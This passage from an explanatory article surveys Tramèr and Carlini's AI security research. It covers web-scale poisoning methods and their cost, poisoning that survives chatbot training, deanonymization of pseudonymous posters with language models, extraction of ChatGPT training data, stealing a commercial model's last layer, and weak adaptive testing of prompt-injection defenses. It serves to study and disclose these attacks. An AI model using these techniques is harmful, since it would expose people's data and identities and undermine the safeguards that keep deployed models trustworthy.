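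Comparing the article with an unpublished draft doesn't solve this problem. Once an article is public, other websites quote and discuss it, so a model trained on those websites may predict the article's text better than the draft's, even if the article itself wasn't in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would work. One is a *canary*, a random string that the owner plants before publication. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, and later ranks all one billion possible numbers by how likely the model finds them. If the number had no influence on the training data, the chance that it would land in the top 1,000 is at most

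1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = one in a million.

The newspaper knows this probability without retraining a model because it chose the number at random. Watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in the published data, can work in a similar way. The third option is to extract a long passage from the model, since a model would almost never reproduce one by chance.

### Poisoning data on the web

Data poisoning is a threat only if an outsider can get material into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to do this.

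Large image datasets are often just lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. The publisher may have checked every image, but the images at those addresses can change before a later user downloads them. When the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The paper calls this a split-view attack, because the publisher and the user see different data.

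The other method targets snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due makes a harmful edit just beforehand. Moderators may remove the edit within minutes, but it remains in the snapshot.

By a rough calculation, such control can be cheap. In a list of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000. A domain name often costs about ten dollars a year, and a single abandoned photo site may have hosted thousands of images. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference concluded that an attacker could poison a substantial share of a dataset at reasonable cost.

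They also noted that the proposed defenses need little extra work. For lists of image addresses, the publisher can store a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, and users can discard any download that doesn't match. This also throws out images that a website has merely resized. Hashes can't help with a snapshot that was bad from the start, but its publisher can hold back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

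*Truth Serum* (2022) is about how poisoning can also make a model leak more of other people's data. Tramèr and two co-authors proposed the question, and Carlini advised on the experiments, which covered both membership inference and extraction from language models. Suppose that, in the worked example above, an attacker plants copies of the record with a wrong label. A model that never saw the real record learns the wrong label, and its average score for the correct one falls from 2 to 0. If the "in" average stays at 4, a score of 5 now gives a ratio of e¹², about 163,000. The two curves are further apart, which makes membership much easier to detect. Privacy tests that don't account for poisoning can therefore underestimate leaks.

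Developers first train a language model on web text and then teach it to be a helpful, harmless chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive this second stage. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned data and tried four attacks: making the model useless, changing its beliefs, making it obey harmful requests and making it reveal its hidden instructions. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the second stage. Making the model useless took only 0.001%. In a dataset of one trillion tokens, these shares would be one billion and ten million tokens.

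These small shares are still a lot of text, and the largest model was small by current standards. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that such studies also looked only at what chatbots write. It examines whether the poison can survive the training of an AI agent and make it take a harmful action.

### Finding the person behind an account

The deanonymization study of February 2026 concerns text that people posted themselves, whether or not a model trained on it. Online pseudonyms have long offered what Lermen and colleagues call practical obscurity. A skilled investigator could often identify the writer, but in most cases nobody would pay for the work. The study measured whether language models remove that protection by doing the work cheaply.

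The team mostly used accounts whose owners they already knew, so they could check the answers without exposing people who wanted to stay hidden. Some users of Hacker News, a technology forum, link to their LinkedIn profile. The team removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether language models could match the accounts to the profiles. On Reddit, they split each person's posts into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. *Precision* is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and *recall* is the share of users it correctly identifies.

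| Task | Candidates | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify 338 Hacker News users | Anyone on the open web | 67% | 90% |
| Match 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | About 89,000 | 45.1% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users across film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |
| Match 5,000 Reddit users' earlier and later comments | 10,000 | About a third | 99% |

An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, had a recall of 0.1% on the LinkedIn task. The open-web search cost $1 to $4 per profile.

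The team also tried to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. The system proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct, though they couldn't be certain.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high, since people who link their accounts probably take less care to stay anonymous. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to generalize better to real pseudonymous accounts. That is plausible, but the only test on people whose identities someone had tried to hide used a small sample of interviews.

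They conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. The evidence is strong for people who post a lot, but it does not fully support the conclusion for people who reveal little. In the film test, at 90% precision, recall was 48.1% for users who mentioned ten or more of the same films in both accounts but 3.1% for those who mentioned only one.

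## How they report weaknesses and how others took up the method

*Responsible disclosure* means telling those affected about a weakness and giving them time to fix it before publishing. Tramèr and Carlini adopted the practice from software security. How much it achieves depends on who can fix the weakness, and machine learning systems have some weaknesses that nobody can fix.

### Research defenses and ChatGPT

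Most academic defenses have no users to protect, so early notice of an attack mainly guards against mistakes by the attackers. Before submitting their 2020 paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defenses and offered code or adversarial examples so the teams could check the attacks. All but one team confirmed the results, and that team never replied. Tramèr and colleagues also released the code for every attack.

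When a commercial product has a flaw, its users remain exposed until the company acts. On July 11, 2023, while working on another paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT sometimes responded strangely to a certain kind of request. On July 31, he and his co-authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, found that long stretches of its output matched a public dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of their paper on August 30 and published it on November 28, after the 90-day waiting period standard in software security. They also sent early drafts to the developers of the open models in the study.

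When the team announced the result, they distinguished a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system, from an exploit, which is a way of taking advantage of it. Suppose a website's database runs any command that a visitor types into a form. A filter that rejects one command stops that exploit, but the next visitor can type a different one. In ChatGPT's case, the exploit was the strange request, which OpenAI could easily block. The vulnerability was that the model had memorized training data and could slip out of its chat behavior. The team later recovered memorized text in a completely different way, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which supports this distinction.

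### Copying the last layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, returned to the question Tramèr had asked in 2016: how much of a secret model can a paying customer copy? They targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = *W* · *g*(prompt)

Here *g*(prompt) is a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the size of the hidden layer, and *W* is a fixed table of weights. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In the first Llama models, for example, *h* was between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary had 32,000 tokens.

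A toy model shows why the scores reveal *h*. Suppose it has a vocabulary of three words and a hidden layer of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives the words the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. Whatever the prompt, the third score is the sum of the other two, so the replies all lie on a plane when plotted as points in three-dimensional space. Because a plane has two dimensions, someone who sees only the scores can work out that the hidden layer has two numbers.

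With a real model, the attacker sends more than *h* different prompts and works out how many dimensions the replies occupy. Rounding errors make this count slightly inexact, so the team looked for a sharp drop in how much each further dimension contributed. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose hidden size is 2,048, they estimated 2,047.

OpenAI showed customers the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let them raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising scores, the team pushed one group of tokens after another into the top five and worked out the full list of scores.

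| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The team published the sizes of the three models that OpenAI had since retired, withheld the other two at the company's request, and deleted the data. They also warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack.

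OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The team had suggested, among other remedies, stopping customers from using both features in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Such changes also restrict customers who adjust token scores for legitimate reasons, such as keeping a model's answers to a fixed format.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers behind it. The attack matters mainly because nobody had previously extracted precise information about the weights of a commercial language model.

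### The dispute over Glaze

Anyone can train an image generator to imitate an artist's style using a few of their pictures. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, is meant to disrupt this training by making small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*.

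The team tried four ways of getting around the tools on the work of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. Online workers compared pairs of generated images, one from a model trained on an artist's protected art and the other from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected art. If the protection made no difference, people would prefer the first image half the time. The best method adds noise to the protected picture and then cleans it up with an AI upscaler. With this method, the median rate at which people preferred the first image was above 40% for every tool. For Glaze, the median was 30% even when the team did not try to get around the protection, whereas the tool's original evaluation implied at most 10%. The difference is probably because the team used a different, freely available training script.

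Hönig and colleagues wanted artists as judges, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits, so they used laypeople. They argue that lay opinion also matters because art buyers are often not experts.

They told Glaze's developers before publishing, and the developers responded with version 2.1, which resists the specific attacks in the paper. An artist can replace the pictures on her own website with newly protected versions. But she can't replace the copies that other people have already downloaded, and a forger can keep those until a better attack exists. Carlini and Tramèr had made the same point in 2021, with other co-authors, about tools that alter photos to defeat facial recognition.

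Hönig and colleagues gave several reasons for publishing anyway. Their methods used tools that predated the protections, so forgers may have been getting around the protections from the start. The protections also make the art look slightly worse, and artists should be able to weigh that against the real benefit. Above all, an artist who trusts a weak tool may post work that she would otherwise have kept offline.

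In its reply, the Glaze team thanked them for the tests and the early warning. It confirmed that the best method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but said the method often damaged the image, especially faces and textured art. After receiving the original code, the team acknowledged that the code produced better images than its own reconstruction of the attack.

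The two sides disagreed more deeply about whether imperfect protection is worth having. The Glaze team compared its tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes beat them. It argued that artists are suffering harm now and that most of them understand they will have to keep updating. Shawn Shan, one of Glaze's developers, conceded in ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* that such tools are "far from future-proof".

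The comparison with virus scanners works only for pictures an artist has yet to post, because a new version of Glaze does nothing for copies a forger already has, whereas a new scanner protects the same computer as the old one. The 30% figure is also awkward for the Glaze team, because it means the protection often failed against people who weren't trying to beat it. Still, the reply is right that a tool can be worth using even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Nasr and colleagues say much the same about filters for language models. The remaining question is whether Glaze leads artists to post work they would otherwise have held back, which a test of images can't show.

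Other researchers have since built LightShed, which detects and removes the changes made by Glaze and its sister tool Nightshade. By then people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*.

### Is withholding an attack more dangerous?

In the ethics statement of their 2025 paper on twelve language-model defenses, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their attack algorithms. They argue that withholding the work would be more dangerous, because developers would keep deploying defenses that only look robust. The argument is convincing if attackers would have found the weakness anyway and readers can do something about it.

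Both conditions held for the model-stealing attack, because another group discovered the same weakness at about the same time and the providers could change their interfaces. The ChatGPT case is less clear. The team estimated that people had spent over a billion hours using the model, and as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed the leak. Attackers might not have found it for a long time, so the 90 days' notice mattered more. In the Glaze case, attackers already had the tools, but readers could only protect future work.

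The argument is also stronger for publishing the fact that a defense fails than for publishing a ready-made attack. Nasr and colleagues think both are necessary, since other researchers need strong attacks to test their own defenses. That is reasonable for research prototypes, but Tramèr and Carlini have withheld some details about commercial models, such as the hidden sizes of GPT-3.5.

### How adaptive testing spread, and where it slipped

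According to the 2020 paper, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. These figures come from three studies of roughly ten defenses each, so they show little more than a trend. "Nearly all" is also slightly overstated, since Carlini (2020) writes in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* that three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack.

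The other ten had tried adaptive attacks that turned out to be too weak. Carlini was concerned that the defenses failed in much the same way as those of 2018, often through gradient masking, even though their authors had argued at length that they had avoided it. He gives three reasons why leading conferences keep accepting broken defenses. First, testing a defense well is difficult, particularly for people who aren't used to thinking like an attacker. Second, there are too few expert reviewers. Each of the three big machine learning conferences was receiving 50 to 100 such defenses at a time, and by chance a few would reach reviewers who couldn't spot a bad test. Third, researchers have an incentive not to break their own defenses, because after six months of work they would have nothing to publish. Carlini adds that reviewers tend to reject papers that claim protection only against a limited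 attacker, which pushes authors to claim too much.

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) describes a different problem with incentives. It counts the attack and defense papers cited in surveys of the field. Most of the surveys cite more attacks, but the ratio depends heavily on the subject. A survey of pitfalls in testing attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while one on mathematically guaranteed robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. The two complaints are compatible, since a field can reward researchers for breaking other people's defenses while punishing them for breaking their own.

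Four years later, broken defenses were still appearing at a leading security conference. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defense with a claimed accuracy of over 60% on handwritten digits when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is impossible because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from medium gray, so the attacker can turn every image into the same gray square. If the ten digits are equally common, no classifier can then score above 10%.

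Carlini changed one line of the test code and the defense's accuracy fell to 0%. Its developers said the code they had released was incomplete, and they added a component that their paper hadn't described. He broke the new version with another one-line change. He then emailed them six times in six weeks for details of a further fix and asked the conference chairs for help. When neither worked, he published. Later that month they sent new code, and he broke it by disabling a single line. He also offered to buy dinner for anyone who breaks the next such paper before he does. His account gives mostly his side of the exchange with the developers, but the gray-square argument doesn't depend on it.

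Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing of language model defenses in 2025 was "strictly worse" than it had been for image defenses a decade earlier. Even researchers who went beyond fixed lists of old attacks typically ran a general attack algorithm without tailoring it to the defense.

Such tests become even less informative as models improve. Ma and colleagues ran a standard set of prompt injections on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, and only 0.3% succeeded. A defense that did nothing would therefore have scored almost perfectly on that model.

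### Adaptive testing in 2026

Many defense papers from 2026 include adaptive attacks, and several credit the two researchers' work. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims" and cites the 2020 paper for the method. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), on systems that look up documents before they answer, follows the same paper and reports that anyone who has read the specification can defeat one of the three layers of protection. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every result comes from an attacker who knows the defense, and the paper identifies the one defense for which resources were too limited to run a properly adaptive attack.

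Some teams have also taken up the more demanding methods. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker for each defended model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retests seven of the twelve defenses from the 2025 study and again finds that a defense that scores well against fixed attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts.

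These examples show that the standard is well known, but not how many researchers meet it. The best count comes from a related field, defenses against hidden triggers planted in a model. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) covers papers from nine conferences and finds that researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 58% of these defenses. The share is roughly 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences, which fits Carlini's remark that people trained in machine learning find it harder to think like an attacker.

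Testing is weaker for AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations still use a fixed attack strategy. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) discusses three earlier defenses for agents that browse the web. One team of developers had prepared its defense for adaptive attacks, another had tested a single fixed instruction aimed at its defense, and the third had not considered tailored attacks.

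An adaptive test can also be too weak. *MINE* (2026) presents a defense against prompt injection and tests it with an attack designed with full knowledge of the defense. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one benchmark and 23.20% on another. This is better than a static evaluation, but it is still one attack design by the people who built the defense. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct what a model's training images looked like, shows what such a test can miss. One defense had held when its developers changed the attack's loss and, separately, its step size, but changing both together exposed a weakness.

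CaMeL belongs to a group of defenses that limit what an agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol, modeled partly on the 2025 study, for attacking these defenses and names CaMeL as a target. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether such defenses would withstand a strong attacker who adapts to them.

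### Who deserves the credit

Most of the rise in adaptive testing between 2017 and 2020 came before Tramèr and Carlini's first joint paper on the subject, so the paper can't have caused it. Carlini contributed a large part through his earlier work with David Wagner and Anish Athalye, and through a 2019 guide to testing defenses that he wrote with many others.

Battista Biggio and colleagues were already studying how to fool trained classifiers in 2013. Aleksander Mądry, whose group made projected gradient descent the standard attack and showed that training against it gives real protection, also co-wrote the 2020 paper. That same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published a set of attacks that researchers can run on an image defense without tuning. Tramèr and Carlini's approach is almost the opposite, because it relies on studying each defense by hand. Croce and Hein's attacks gave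 the many researchers who would never do that a much better minimum test.

The joint 2020 paper showed that adaptive tests were often poor and explained how to improve them. The 2025 paper applied the same standard to language models. Maksym Andriushchenko, Croce and Nicolas Flammarion had already broken the safeguards of leading models with simple adaptive attacks.

The two researchers have also influenced Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich, where Robert Hönig and Javier Rando led the Glaze study. Edoardo Debenedetti, Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Tramèr but not Carlini, built AgentDojo, an environment for testing AI agents that has 97 tasks and 629 security cases. Several of the 2026 papers use it. AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks, and developers can report a score on those without writing their own. MetaSecAlign, one of the defenses that failed in the 2025 study, had let through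 only 2% of the ready-made attacks.
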